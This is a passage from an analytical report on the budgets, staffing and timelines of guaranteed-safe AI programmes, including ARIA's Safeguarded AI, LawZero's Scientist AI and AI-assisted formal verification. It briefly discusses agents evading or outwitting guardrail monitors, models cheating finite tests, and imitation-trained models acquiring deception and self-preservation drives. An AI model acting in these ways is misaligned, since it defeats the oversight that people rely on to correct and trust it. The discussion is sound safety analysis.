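These figures are too high because some of the money would have gone on computing, equipment, legal advice and, where it applied, value-added tax. If the machine-learning organisation had spent half of its £18m on computing, the total would fall by 45 to 90 person-years. The assumed cost per person-year may also be too low for machine-learning specialists. The £1m for writing proposals would have paid for at most 2.9 person-years, at more than £340,000 per person-year. Those grants are a poor guide to salaries because they could also cover the legal and accounting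 costs of founding an institution. They are still a reason not to treat £200,000 as a firm upper limit.

Staff numbers would also have risen, from well below the programme's average in 2024 to well above it near the end. The £18m award and the second applications phase, which together came to £26.4m, were scheduled for 2026 and 2027, as was most of the infrastructure money.

Even the lower average of 85 people exceeds the 10 to 50 full-time staff that an outside survey estimated for the whole field of guaranteed-safe AI in 2024. But Safeguarded AI's entire budget would have paid for only a quarter to half of the nearly 1,200 person-years it might take to read the papers for the open agency architecture's world model.

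### Compute

None of the six calls gives a figure for compute in processor-hours or pounds. Dalrymple told theorists that they could budget for computing and that ARIA preferred to rent it from cloud providers because the grants were short, but named no amount. In its February 2025 call for infrastructure, ARIA asked for software that runs efficiently on graphics processors but did not estimate how many the software would need.

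The machine-learning strand would have used the most compute by far. Dalrymple asked its applicants to propose how they would divide money, compute and staff among the four objectives in 2026 and 2027. ARIA's *Call for proposals* (2025), the administrative form for the same award, requires a cost breakdown but sets no sum for compute. Applicants also had to explain how they would get enough compute without compromising their independence, and how they would work with bodies such as the AI Research Resource, the UK's public supercomputing facilities for AI. A company or the government might therefore have supplied much of the compute, in which case its cost would not have appeared in the £59m.

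The theory call comes closest to giving a technical scale. In it, Dalrymple wanted the language to handle neural networks with 100 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and to reason about their internal structure. Networks of this size are tiny compared with leading language models, but they fit a plan to certify small, specialised controllers and keep the large models that help train them in a secure facility. The parameter count does not indicate how much computation a proof would need, because that also depends on the world model and the specification.

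Applicants for the £18m also had to predict how their measures of progress would improve over the two years. They had to include the general improvement in AI that they expected from other developers, "assuming no slowdown", and explain how they would use increasingly automated AI research to speed up their own work. If governments had halted the development of more capable models in 2026, the organisation would have had to search for proofs with the models that already existed, and its two-year forecasts would no longer have applied.

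## What other guaranteed-safe AI programmes say they need

In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300m to LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025 to build AI that is honest by design. At C$1.85 to the pound, that is about £160m, more than two and a half times ARIA's budget for Safeguarded AI. Bengio also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which named the guaranteed-safe family and lists his work among seven central examples. But LawZero is building something different from a gatekeeper, so its figures are not estimates for the same job.

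### How Scientist AI would work

LawZero's planned system, Scientist AI, is at its core a predictor that takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that the statement is true. Today's language models learn first to predict what a person would write next, and then to give answers that people reward. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, Bengio blamed both steps for deceptive behaviour. He said that learning to imitate people passes on human drives such as self-preservation, and that learning from rewards can teach a model to pursue goals that nobody gave it.

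Bengio would use much the same text but label it differently. Developers would tag most statements as "communication acts", meaning only that somebody made the claim. They would tag a much smaller set as fact, including proved theorems and scientific measurements. In training, the network must explain why people said what they said and estimate the probability that each claim is true. If thousands of people write that the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they hold a false belief.

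The difference would matter on a power grid. Suppose half of the old transformers are faulty, and the contractor who inspects them reports "sound" for 99% of the good ones and 80% of the faulty ones. A model that imitates the contractor will write "sound" about 90% of the time. Scientist AI is supposed to work out whether the transformer is sound, and by Bayes' theorem, a transformer with a clean report still has about a 45% chance of being faulty.

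LawZero plans to use the predictor first as a guardrail that would estimate the probability that each action proposed by an existing AI agent causes harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. The second, more ambitious use is an agent built from the same network, which would choose actions by using the predictor to estimate which ones are likely to achieve the user's goal safely. Bengio wants to train the agent and its guardrail together because an agent trained separately could learn to find the cases that the guardrail gets wrong. Joint training can steer the agent away from cases where the guardrail's estimates are uncertain.

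### A different guarantee

Bengio promises an "exponentially small" probability that the system will achieve a goal that is both challenging and harmful. By "challenging" he means something that an untrained network with random parameters could do only by extraordinary luck. Training starts from such a network and penalises departures from the ideal predictor. An elaborate harmful plan would require a large departure, so training pushes the network away from such plans. The argument holds only if developers meet certain conditions when training the system, and it does not cover people who deliberately use the AI for harm.

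This guarantee would not satisfy the grid operator who wants the chance of a blackout below 1 in 10,000 a year. A random network running a grid would probably black it out within hours, so causing a blackout is not a challenging goal in Bengio's sense, and the guarantee does not exclude it. The guardrail could still estimate the risk of a blackout, but the estimate would be learned and would not come with a certificate that a small program could check.

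Bengio's Scientist AI would require much less modelling effort. He told 80,000 Hours that the dominant approach to safe-by-design AI needs a mathematical formula for harm, which he considers "essentially impossible" to write for domains that involve people and society. Scientist AI would instead accept the word "harm" in ordinary language. If a statement about harm has several plausible readings, the predictor should become less certain, and the guardrail would probably reject the action. Nobody would have to write the world model either, because the network would learn one in training.

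The drawback of this saving is that nobody can review a world model inside a neural network line by line, as Dalrymple wants people to do with his. It would help that the network's hypotheses would be in ordinary language, but a reader would still have to trust that the network had weighted them correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this by accepting looser grades of guarantee where nobody can define harm formally or find a certificate. Scientist AI seems to be one of the programmes that would offer a looser guarantee.

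### LawZero's money and staff

LawZero started with about US$30m and about 15 staff, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025). Bengio told Axios that the money should fund the basic research for about 18 months, until about December 2026. That is an estimate of how long the money would last, and "basic research" is not one of the three endpoints.

The launch figures imply spending of US$20m a year. With 15 staff, that would be over US$1.3m per person, far more than salaries would take. Bengio must have been planning for a much larger team, a lot of compute or both, and he said he wanted to hire many more people.

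A grant from the Gates Foundation helped take the total above US$35m, The Logic reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. The extra US$5m would pay for three more months at the launch rate. When LawZero then sought government money, its vice-president Catherine Saine could not yet say how much it wanted from Ottawa or in total, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. The C$300m that followed may therefore reflect what two governments were willing to offer as much as any estimate of what the work would cost.

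Canada is contributing C$150m to LawZero and Germany €100m, according to Yoon (2026), in *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?* LawZero's announcement (2026) gives the total as "up to" C$300m. The organisation will use the money to enlarge its research team, open a Berlin office and set up dedicated computing in Canada with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C, according to Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

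How long the C$300m lasts depends on how fast LawZero grows. At its launch rate of about C$27m a year, the money would last 11 years. If LawZero spent it over three years, it could spend nearly four times as much each year. If half went on computing, the rest would pay for 400 to 800 person-years of work, at the £100,000 to £200,000 per person-year assumed earlier for Safeguarded AI. LawZero has not published a staffing requirement to compare with that.

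### The compute for a guardrail and for an agent

Bengio does not expect Scientist AI to cost much more to train than an ordinary model of the same size. It can use the same network designs and training methods, and only the training objective and data preparation change. But a guardrail is an additional model, and Bengio agreed when the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that an equally capable one would roughly double the compute.

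Earlier in the interview, Bengio said that a guardrail needs less compute than the agent it watches, because it specialises in predicting harm. But he also criticised the small monitors that companies use today, saying a smarter agent could find loopholes in them. The compute needed therefore depends on how much smaller than the agent a guardrail can be before the agent outwits it. Bengio gave no figure for that, so doubling is the safer assumption for a budget.

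The agent is a much bigger undertaking. Bengio thinks it needs about as much compute as the most advanced models of the day, and said that "my little nonprofit wouldn't be able to do that". Companies, governments or philanthropists would have to fund it. To persuade them, LawZero first has to show on small models, or by fine-tuning existing ones, that the method makes a model more honest without making it less capable.

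That interview took place in April 2026, five months before the Canadian and German commitment. The new money can pay for larger experiments, but C$300m is not the price of the agent, because the agent will need more compute whenever the leading companies train a bigger model.

### LawZero's dates

Bengio's clearest statement about time is that the path he sees is "not something that's going to take a decade", because the design is close to current AI. Like Dalrymple's "<15 years", this is an upper limit, but it covers only the technical work, while Dalrymple's figure covers the whole acute risk period. Bengio does not think technical safety would end that period by itself. Someone could remove the guardrail, or a small group could use obedient AI to seize power, so he also wants countries to agree to develop advanced AI only by safe methods and not to use it to dominate one another.

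Bengio asked for more compute, research engineers and researchers for "the coming year or two" to speed up the work, but he did not say it would be finished by then. He prefers a plan with an "anytime answer", so that LawZero has something usable whenever time runs out, with stronger guarantees the longer it has. The first version would be a "scrappy" predictor. The mathematics probably does not apply to it, because it will not meet all the conditions. Bengio thinks that if companies added it to their monitors, it would reduce the risk somewhat and leave more time to build the agent.

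The theory has moved fairly quickly. In April, Bengio said he had had the intuitions for almost two years and had spent about eight months turning them into precise mathematics. LawZero released a paper with the mathematical framework in July, which it announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The first working products should follow in 2027, according to Be Giant's magazine article *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). That date is for a first demonstration, most likely of the guardrail. LawZero has published no completion date for the agent.

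In introducing the interview, Wiblin notes that critics doubt the method would be as solid in practice as in theory and worry that it will come too late to matter. The objection about timing is stronger against the agent than against the guardrail. An agent has to match the leading models to replace them, and those keep improving while LawZero raises money. A guardrail can be useful earlier, and even a less intelligent one would give an independent judgement, since developers would have trained it differently from the system it watches. A halt would help the agent catch up by stopping the leading models from improving.

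### Provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* has a much more demanding aim than LawZero's. It proposes powerful AI systems that provably meet requirements set by people and run on hardware that provably meets its own specification. AI would search for the proofs and help people work out what a trained network has learned, so that they could prove things about it.

Their forecast of "soon" is for feasibility and depends on AI becoming good enough at both tasks. A finished system could come years later. The paper ends with a list of challenge problems for readers to work on. The list can help a researcher choose a project, but a planner would need to know how many people each problem requires and which ones have to come first.

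Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro followed it with an essay, *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), which also proposes work for others to do. Neither text seems to include a total budget, a headcount or a completion date.

### What the programmes leave out

| Programme | Money | Start | Completion | Modelling effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open agency architecture | Less than the Large Hadron Collider, for the world model | Consortium by 2029 | No date | About two million papers to review; no estimate for formalising them |
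| Safeguarded AI, as planned | £59m | Mid-2024 | Products or pilots in narrow domains by the end of 2027 | About £540,000 per team for the first models; no person-years |
| LawZero | About US$30m, then up to C$300m | June 2025 | First products in 2027; no date for the agent | The network learns the world model; no figure for preparing the data |
| Provably safe systems | No figure | No date | Feasible "soon" | No figure |

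The table has the most entries for money and start dates, which funders have to settle before anyone can begin. Completion dates exist only for early products. Researchers would be guessing if they promised a date for a general workflow, but without one, nobody can add up the figures to get the length of a halt.

The gap in modelling effort may be more serious, because the programmes disagree about whether the work is necessary. Dalrymple's plans need experts to write and check a model of every domain. Bengio expects a network to learn the equivalent from text and data, which would remove the largest of the tasks that nobody has estimated. Governments that ended a halt on the strength of Bengio's approach would be relying on a guarantee that the AI has no harmful aims of its own, and would still have no proven limit on how often it causes a blackout by mistake.

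## How the Safeguarded AI programme departed from its plan

Safeguarded AI is the only one of these programmes to have published both a budget and dated milestones, so it is the best test of how such plans turn out. ARIA began changing the programme in autumn 2025, a little over a year after the first grants. By May 2026 the agency had cancelled the largest award, dropped the planned products for physical industries, appointed a new director and rewritten the programme's purpose, but had kept the closing date.

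### The cancelled award

Applications for the £18m machine-learning award were due by 1 October 2025, and Dalrymple planned to tell applicants the result on 17 November, but no one received the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview dated 28 November, Dalrymple recalls telling Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not select no one. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not considered abandoning the selection so close to the deadline. On their next call, ARIA's chief executive agreed.

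Dalrymple's reason was the speed of AI progress. For 12 months, every leading model had been more capable than he had expected by then. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests how long a task AI models can complete, had also exceeded his expectations. After four or five such models in a row, he treated it as a trend. He now expected many of the abilities the award was meant to develop "to come online soon by default".

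Weak applications were probably not the main reason for the decision. His account places it around the deadline, whereas ARIA had scheduled its review of the full proposals for late October.

ARIA acted on Dalrymple's forecast before anyone had tested it. The applications may contain some direct evidence, because he had asked each team to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already performed on the four machine-learning objectives, but he cites none of those measurements in the interview.

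Part of the forecast has since come true. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This is strong evidence that AI models learned to write proofs about software without ARIA's £18m. It is much weaker evidence about the objective of building world models, since a model that can prove things about a program may still be unable to work out how often an electrical transformer fails.

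The £18m now looks like more than such a programme must spend on machine learning if it can wait for AI companies to develop the abilities it needs. Those abilities were still expensive, but the companies paid for them and kept improving their models because no halt prevented it. A government that began a halt could rely on the abilities that existed by then, but could not assume that companies would develop more.

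ARIA also gave up the non-profit that the award would have created, with a board answerable to humanity at large. The new plan relies on AI companies that have no such obligation to the programme.

The money went into the tooling strand, which until then had focused on controllers for physical systems. Dalrymple widened it to include software and hardware verification, groups of AI agents whose work people can audit, and less formal kinds of knowledge. ARIA will release the tools as open source, and he hopes AI companies will train their models on them. A company that trains a model to write code usually rewards it for passing a finite set of tests, which the model can learn to cheat. A proof checker is much harder to cheat, because the proof has to cover every case. If this works, each generation of models will be better at using ARIA's tools, and AI companies will have paid for the training.

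### From power grids to cybersecurity

ARIA then reviewed the applications strand and announced in early 2026 that it would not open the £8.4m call for the second phase, in which teams were to build products for physical industries. The first-phase teams could finish their projects, and ARIA considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. The team from HASH, for example, has built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains and is now developing and testing products with industrial partners. ARIA does not report a certified controller from that work.

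The safe control of physical systems at scale therefore remains untested. ARIA dropped this work for reasons other than a failure of the modelling, but it had not shown that the modelling could succeed. The most doubtful part of the plan was whether the first phase's handwritten models were accurate enough to support a guarantee that an operator would accept, and the second phase would have tested this.

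Dalrymple also stepped down as director between January and May 2026 and became the programme's technical adviser. Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, succeeded him. The new appointment probably explains little of the departure from the plan, because Dalrymple himself had abandoned the machine-learning award, and by November 2025 his leading idea for a demonstration was already a formally verified firewall.

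Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 he also cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. ARIA does not mention this in explaining either change, but someone who believes the lower figure has less reason to fund the strictest guarantees or wait years for them.

The case for cybersecurity is that it is urgent and gives faster feedback. AI models have become good at finding flaws in software, and power grids, water systems and air traffic control now send data over the internet that they once sent over dedicated wires. A team can test a piece of software within weeks, while showing that a new way of running a grid works might take years.

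Verifying a firewall requires a far simpler world model than verifying a grid controller. To prove that only commands from authorised operators can reach a substation, a team has to model the firewall's code and the messages it might receive, but not the weather, electricity demand or the failure rate of generators. Because the proof leaves out these factors, it does not show that the authorised commands will maintain the power supply.

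In the programme's May 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA limits its claims to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist of sending data to a machine. This excludes tricking staff, exploiting badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers and reading secrets from a chip's physical emissions. ARIA argues that defenders against pure cyber attacks can in principle describe every way an attacker might get in. It attributes 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks to this category, so most of the cost comes from attacks that the proofs would not address.

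In 2024, Dalrymple left verified software out of the programme because AI researchers already believed in it. ARIA had good reason to reverse his decision once AI made attacks easier, but the programme is now a less demanding test of guaranteed-safe AI than the one he designed.

### Eight projects in eight-week sprints

The May call offered £20m for between three and six "blue teams" and one independent "red team", working in eight-week sprints. Each blue team spends six weeks building a software component and proving that it meets a stated specification. The red team spends the next week trying to break it, and in the last week the blue team studies the results and agrees on a harder target with ARIA. Possible targets include the part of a server that handles remote logins and the software that decides which devices may join a private network.

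Red-teaming matters even when a proof is valid, because the specification may have left something out. Ammann makes the same point in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, where she says it is "genuinely hard" to get the specification and assumptions right for a real system. AI can shorten the search for a proof without making the specification and assumptions any easier to get right.

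ARIA has since committed £22m to eight projects, more than it had planned for. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The average is £2.75m per project, within the £2.1m to £4.2m per team that Dalrymple had budgeted for products in physical industries. The similarity probably reflects how ARIA sizes its grants and is not evidence that the two kinds of work cost the same.

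The call contains the programme's first published figure for compute. ARIA expects teams to have two to four people and to budget up to £200,000 for compute per sprint on average. A blue team that began in September 2026 would have time for about seven sprints before the work ends in November 2027, so its compute could cost £1.4m, nearly half of a £3m grant. For a team of three, the rest of the grant comes to more than £400,000 per person-year, at least twice the rate assumed earlier for converting the programme's budget into staff. If all eight teams are of the expected size, £22m pays for only 16 to 32 people.

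Ammann writes that the whole £18m moved to tooling. If so, and if £22m for cybersecurity replaces the £8.4m for physical industries, the published budgets total about £70m, but ARIA still puts the programme at £59m. Some of the £18m may have gone to cybersecurity instead, or earlier work may have cost less than planned. Either way, the current split between tooling and applications is uncertain by more than £10m.

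ARIA's programme page listed no results by early December 2026. ARIA had planned to start the first projects on 1 September, so a team that began on time would have faced the red team once by then. The first substantial evidence should come in early 2027, when a workshop is due after three sprints, according to the call for proposals. More teams may join, since ARIA expects to fund a small number of further projects in quarterly rounds, and Innovate UK Business Connect gave 31 October as the next cut-off for proposals.

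Good results would not necessarily show that the programme's own tools work, because Ammann invites teams in her letter to "take whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on". A team could succeed with a commercial model and an existing proof checker, without the modelling language that ARIA's theorists are designing.

### A purpose that no longer depends on agreement

The original thesis had a political aim as well as a technical one. A gatekeeper that worked in a real industry would help persuade governments and companies that nobody should deploy powerful AI without one. For this plan to reduce the danger, developers would have to keep their riskiest models away from the public, because a gatekeeper cannot protect against a model that people can use without it. States and companies would also have to agree on the method in time.

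ARIA has given up on the first of these conditions, saying that AI progress falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can do both good and harm, as when a model finds software flaws for defenders and attackers alike. ARIA does not say which releases it has in mind, or whether "openly available" means that people can download a model or merely use it. But it contrasts the gatekeeper with the ordinary chat interface, through which customers can send a model almost any request, so it may count a model as openly available if the public can use it.

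Ammann is more cautious about the second condition. The May 2026 thesis describes timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow as "less likely", without giving a probability or naming the events behind the judgement. The claim is narrow, because states could agree to cap the training of new models for a few years without agreeing on how to certify an AI system. But if a halt is to end only when AI is provably safe, states must eventually agree on what counts as proof, and Ammann, who directs the largest public programme in the field, has become less hopeful about such an agreement.

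Ammann proposes making society more resilient instead. A verified firewall protects a water company even if no rival state has signed an agreement and an attacker has a powerful model without safeguards. The programme's new purpose is therefore more robust to political failure. It is also more modest, because hardening software blocks some of the ways an AI could cause a catastrophe but does not make the AI itself safe.

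As a result, the plan no longer includes its most distant endpoint, the end of the acute risk period, and Ammann's thesis contains no estimate for it. She hopes that working examples will gradually change what governance experts think is achievable, which might make an agreement easier later, but the programme's success no longer depends on one.

Faster AI progress thus made the old plan's technical work seem to require fewer resources, but it also undermined a condition that the work needed to be useful. An estimate based only on the first effect will be too optimistic.

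### The date that stayed and the work that changed

The tooling strand has kept closest to the original plan. When Ammann took over, ARIA said that the strand's existing contracts, funding and objectives would not change, and by May 2026 it had allocated all of the strand's money. ARIA had funded 22 theory projects, more than the 10 to 16 it expected, and in August 2026 it listed 15 as active and seven as closed. The closed projects did not necessarily fail, since the first round of theory grants was only meant to last until September 2025. Vanessa Kosoy's learning theory project is among those closed, although Ammann still wants a language that can express the kind of uncertainty infra-Bayesianism was meant to handle.

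The theorists were due to deliver the full specification of that language in September 2026. At the start of December, ARIA's programme page had no announcement of this. They may have delivered it privately, so the milestone is unconfirmed. The September date is the most informative one left from the original schedule, because the developers need the specification to finish their software in 2027.

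Cancelling the machine-learning award also left the finished code without a maintainer. Ammann now says the programme is still trying to figure out who will maintain the tools, document them and set standards for them. A general workflow would need that upkeep for as long as people relied on it, and none of the published budgets covers it.

The programme is still due to close at the end of 2027, but ARIA has kept that date by changing what it will deliver. Closing on time with several verified pieces of software would be an achievement, but it would not show that three and a half years is enough to build a certified controller for a power grid, because ARIA is no longer trying to build one.

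The change of plan also doesn't show that a gatekeeper is impossible to build, since nobody built one and saw it fail. ARIA encourages its directors to change course early, and Dalrymple praised it for backing them "before the picture is complete". A more patient funder might have continued with physical industries and would by now know more about whether the method works there. The programme's record has little bearing on LawZero, whose approach doesn't use handwritten world models.

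The departure from the plan is more informative about forecasting. Dalrymple had thought about the plan for years and had asked applicants to allow for rapid progress in AI. Yet within about 18 months of the programme's launch, that progress had overturned his view of what its largest award was worth. Estimates that look 10 or 15 years ahead depend on the same kind of forecast over a much longer period, and could be wrong by years in either direction.

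Ammann may launch another call for applications in 2027, depending on how far the methods have spread beyond cybersecurity by then. That call could give the programme one more chance to try the methods on a power grid. A team funded through it would have less than a year before the programme closed, whereas the original plan allowed about a year and a half to build the product.

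## What formal proof has cost, by hand and with AI

Of the three components of guaranteed-safe AI, the effort required is best documented for the verifier. Long before AI models could write proofs, a few teams finished machine-checked proofs about real software and recorded how many years they took. AI models now write such proofs in weeks, and ARIA was counting on this development when it cancelled its machine-learning award. The older projects still show which parts of the work took the most time, and therefore what AI has to speed up.

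### Twenty person-years for a small kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which memory and devices. Its developers in Sydney finished the first proof of its code in 2009. They used Isabelle, a proof assistant, which is a program in which people write out a proof and a small trusted core checks every step. They proved functional correctness, meaning that the kernel's C code never does anything its specification rules out. If the compiler and the hardware work as assumed, it follows that the kernel cannot crash or get stuck in an infinite loop.

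Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the kernel has 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covers 7,500. The proof itself is 200,000 lines long. Design, programming and verification together took about 25 person-years, and the proof accounted for about 20 of those. Nine of the 20 went to research, tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and the other 11 were specific to seL4. The team expected the proof for a second kernel of the same kind to take only six person-years.

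Writing the specification took about four person-months. Most of the proof effort went into invariants, facts that must hold before and after everything the kernel does. One invariant is that any reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right type. Deleting an object could break this invariant unless several others also hold. The team had to think of and then prove more than 150 invariants, most of them interrelated.

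Work on the seL4 proofs continued after 2009. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes later proofs about the compiled binary code and about access control. Each new type of processor also needs its own proofs. For the 64-bit ARM design, Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the seL4 proofs, announced proofs of functional correctness in April 2024, integrity in April 2025 and confidentiality in August 2026. The last announcement came more than two years after the first, even though the kernel's original proof was already 15 years old in 2024.

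### A compiler and a helicopter

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Its author, Leroy, proved that the translated program behaves as the original specifies. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* reports 42,000 lines of Coq, another proof assistant, and about three person-years of work. The compiler itself accounts for 14% of the lines, the proof for 76%, and the specification, which defines what programs in each language mean, for the remaining 10%. Two years later, the talk *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) put the totals at 50,000 lines and four person-years.

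Leroy reduced the proof work partly by checking some of the compiler's results instead of proving that the method behind them was correct. A compiler has to decide which of a program's variables to keep in the processor's few fast registers, and two variables in use at the same time must not share one. The method that makes this choice is hard to prove correct, so Leroy left it unverified and wrote a simple checker, proved correct, that rejects any bad assignment. Dalrymple's plan for Safeguarded AI relies on the same idea when it lets untrusted AI systems search for certificates.

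DARPA, the research agency of the US military, tried these methods on whole vehicles. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) began in 2012 and worked on a quadcopter and Boeing's Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter. The teams ran seL4 underneath the helicopter's mission software, so that an attacker who took over one program could not reach the others. For the quadcopter, they wrote flight software in a language that rules out common memory errors. In one test, DARPA gave professional hackers access to a non-critical part of the helicopter's computer, but they failed to reach the flight controls from there.

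HACMS does not give a usable ratio of effort to code. The teams proved different things about different parts, left much of the software unverified, and started with a kernel that had already taken 20 person-years of work.

### From a thousand lines to a million

The other two projects do allow a rough calculation:

| Project | Code covered | Proof | Person-years | Per 1,000 lines | For a million lines |
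|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, all proof work | 7,500 lines of C | 200,000 lines | 20 | 2.7 | 2,700 |
| seL4, without the reusable tools | 7,500 lines of C | 200,000 lines | 11 | 1.5 | 1,500 |
| A second kernel like seL4 (the team's estimate) | Similar | Not estimated | 6 | 0.8 | 800 |
| CompCert, including writing the compiler | About 5,900 lines of Coq | About 32,000 lines | 3 | 0.5 | 500 |

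At the £100,000 to £200,000 per person-year assumed earlier for Safeguarded AI, verifying a million lines would cost between £50m and £540m. ARIA's whole £59m would pay for verifying about 110,000 to 220,000 lines at seL4's full rate.

The last column extrapolates from a small project by a factor of more than 100, and it could be too high or too low. A million lines is 133 times the verified part of seL4, but a system that size has nearly 18,000 times as many pairs of parts that might interfere with each other. If the number of invariants grows with the number of interactions, the effort will grow much faster than the code. The seL4 developers also designed their kernel to be verified, which is rare for million-line systems. But a line of Coq does more than a line of C, so CompCert looks like more work per line than it was.

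Other considerations lower the figure. Functional correctness is one of the strongest properties anyone proves about software, and proving only that a program never reads outside its own memory takes much less work. HACMS also suggests that if a small verified kernel keeps the critical parts separate from the rest, it may be enough to verify the kernel and those parts instead of all million lines.

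Staffing would have been the tighter limit before AI. To do 2,700 person-years of work in five years, a project would have needed 540 people who knew both theorem proving and the system in question, and few people know both.

### What AI did with seL4's own theorems

Because seL4's proofs are public, researchers have used its theorems to test AI models. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-4 had the best earlier result, proving 27% of 340 theorems. They trained a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, on existing seL4 proofs with an explanation added to each step. It proved 52% of 660 theorems held out of its training data. That is about double the earlier rate, but the comparison is inexact because the two sets of theorems differ. The model is small enough for a company to run on its own computers, which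 matters if the code is secret.

A month later, He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, reached 77.6% with models of a similar size. Their program uses the model only to suggest the next step of a proof. Isabelle checks each suggestion, and when one fails, the program tries to repair it, for instance by replacing a lemma that does not exist with a similar one that does. The program then searches for counterexamples to what remains to be proved, discards any partial proof for which it finds one, and continues from the most promising of the rest.

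Experts who worked with the system spent 71% less effort on writing proofs, on average. If the same saving had applied to all 11 person-years specific to seL4, the proof would have taken about three person-years, or 0.4 per thousand lines.

The success rates in these tests are too generous as an estimate for a new kernel, because the model receives a theorem that somebody has already stated, along with the supporting definitions and earlier lemmas. The people who verified seL4 had to discover the invariants first, and they changed many of them as they went. The tests deliberately cover only the writing of proofs. Their percentages are still a better guide to reliability than most announcements of finished projects, because the list of theorems was fixed before the model attempted it.

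### Weeks instead of years

By autumn 2026, AI models were verifying whole pieces of software. In October, Anthropic reported security proofs for 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for finding bugs automatically. The work also turned up bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof for the libraries, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). In November, Google DeepMind used AlphaProof Code on the messaging app Signal. AI agents proved key security properties of the app's compiled code in four weeks, according to AI Founders' *DeepMind's Agents Wrote 6.5 Million Lines of Proof for Signal* (2026). The agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof, and people wrote 26,000 lines.

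These projects proved selected security properties, so comparing their weeks with the years spent on seL4 doesn't give a valid speed-up. AI Founders likewise notes that the result does not prove Signal secure. But even selected properties would have been very hard for a human team to prove about the compiled code of a widely used app.

A project with a known amount of expert labour gives a better idea of how much work formal proof takes. The project began with a fault in Lean, the proof assistant that most AI provers now use. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because its kernel, the small program that everyone trusts to check proofs, omitted a necessary check. The proof also passed a week-old version of the main independent checker because of a second, unrelated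 bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the developers had a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report. The episode is still a warning for guaranteed-safe AI, which depends on a checker that a capable and untrusted AI cannot fool.

The Lean developer Joachim Breitner wanted a checker with its own proof of correctness. On 30 July, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), Breitner instructed Claude to build a checker that would justify every step in set theory. Breitner abandoned it after a few weeks because it was too slow to be practical. Its successor, con-leche, comes with one general proof that it never accepts a false theorem, as long as set theory is consistent and the compiler works. Claude wrote the program and the proof "under heavy supervision", according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), which announced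 con-leche's release on 15 October.

That was eleven weeks after Breitner's first instructions. Even if Breitner had done nothing else in that time, the supervision would come to less than a quarter of a person-year. A largely human effort to verify a Lean checker, led by Mario Carneiro, had already been running for years. Breitner's project benefited from it, because con-leche's proof follows a set-theoretic model of Lean that Carneiro had worked out. AI did the writing, but an expert recognised that the first design was a dead end and knew which existing theory to build on.

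### Seventeen million lines, or 76,000

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. Five days later Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked both versions by computer and found no errors. Sernau also posted a 300,000-line edition for people to read.

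The verification of seL4 produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that rate, the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have taken 1,700 person-years and the second fewer than eight, although they prove the same theorems and appeared within a week of each other.

Length was a tolerable measure of effort when people wrote the proofs. Each line took time to write and maintain, so people looked for general lemmas they could reuse. An extra line takes an AI model almost no effort, and it can repeat an argument many times where a person would have stated it once. The 180 million lines for the open-source libraries are 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, but they do not represent 900 times the work or assurance.

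One academic's summer project shows how cheaply AI can now produce lines of formal proof. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes asking Claude to turn a recent paper in financial mathematics into an Isabelle proof. In three weeks, on a personal subscription, Claude produced more than 100,000 lines, half as many as for seL4. Traytel, who claims to be clueless about financial mathematics, mostly encouraged the model to keep going. The original paper already contained the proof in ordinary mathematical prose, so Claude did not have to invent the main argument.

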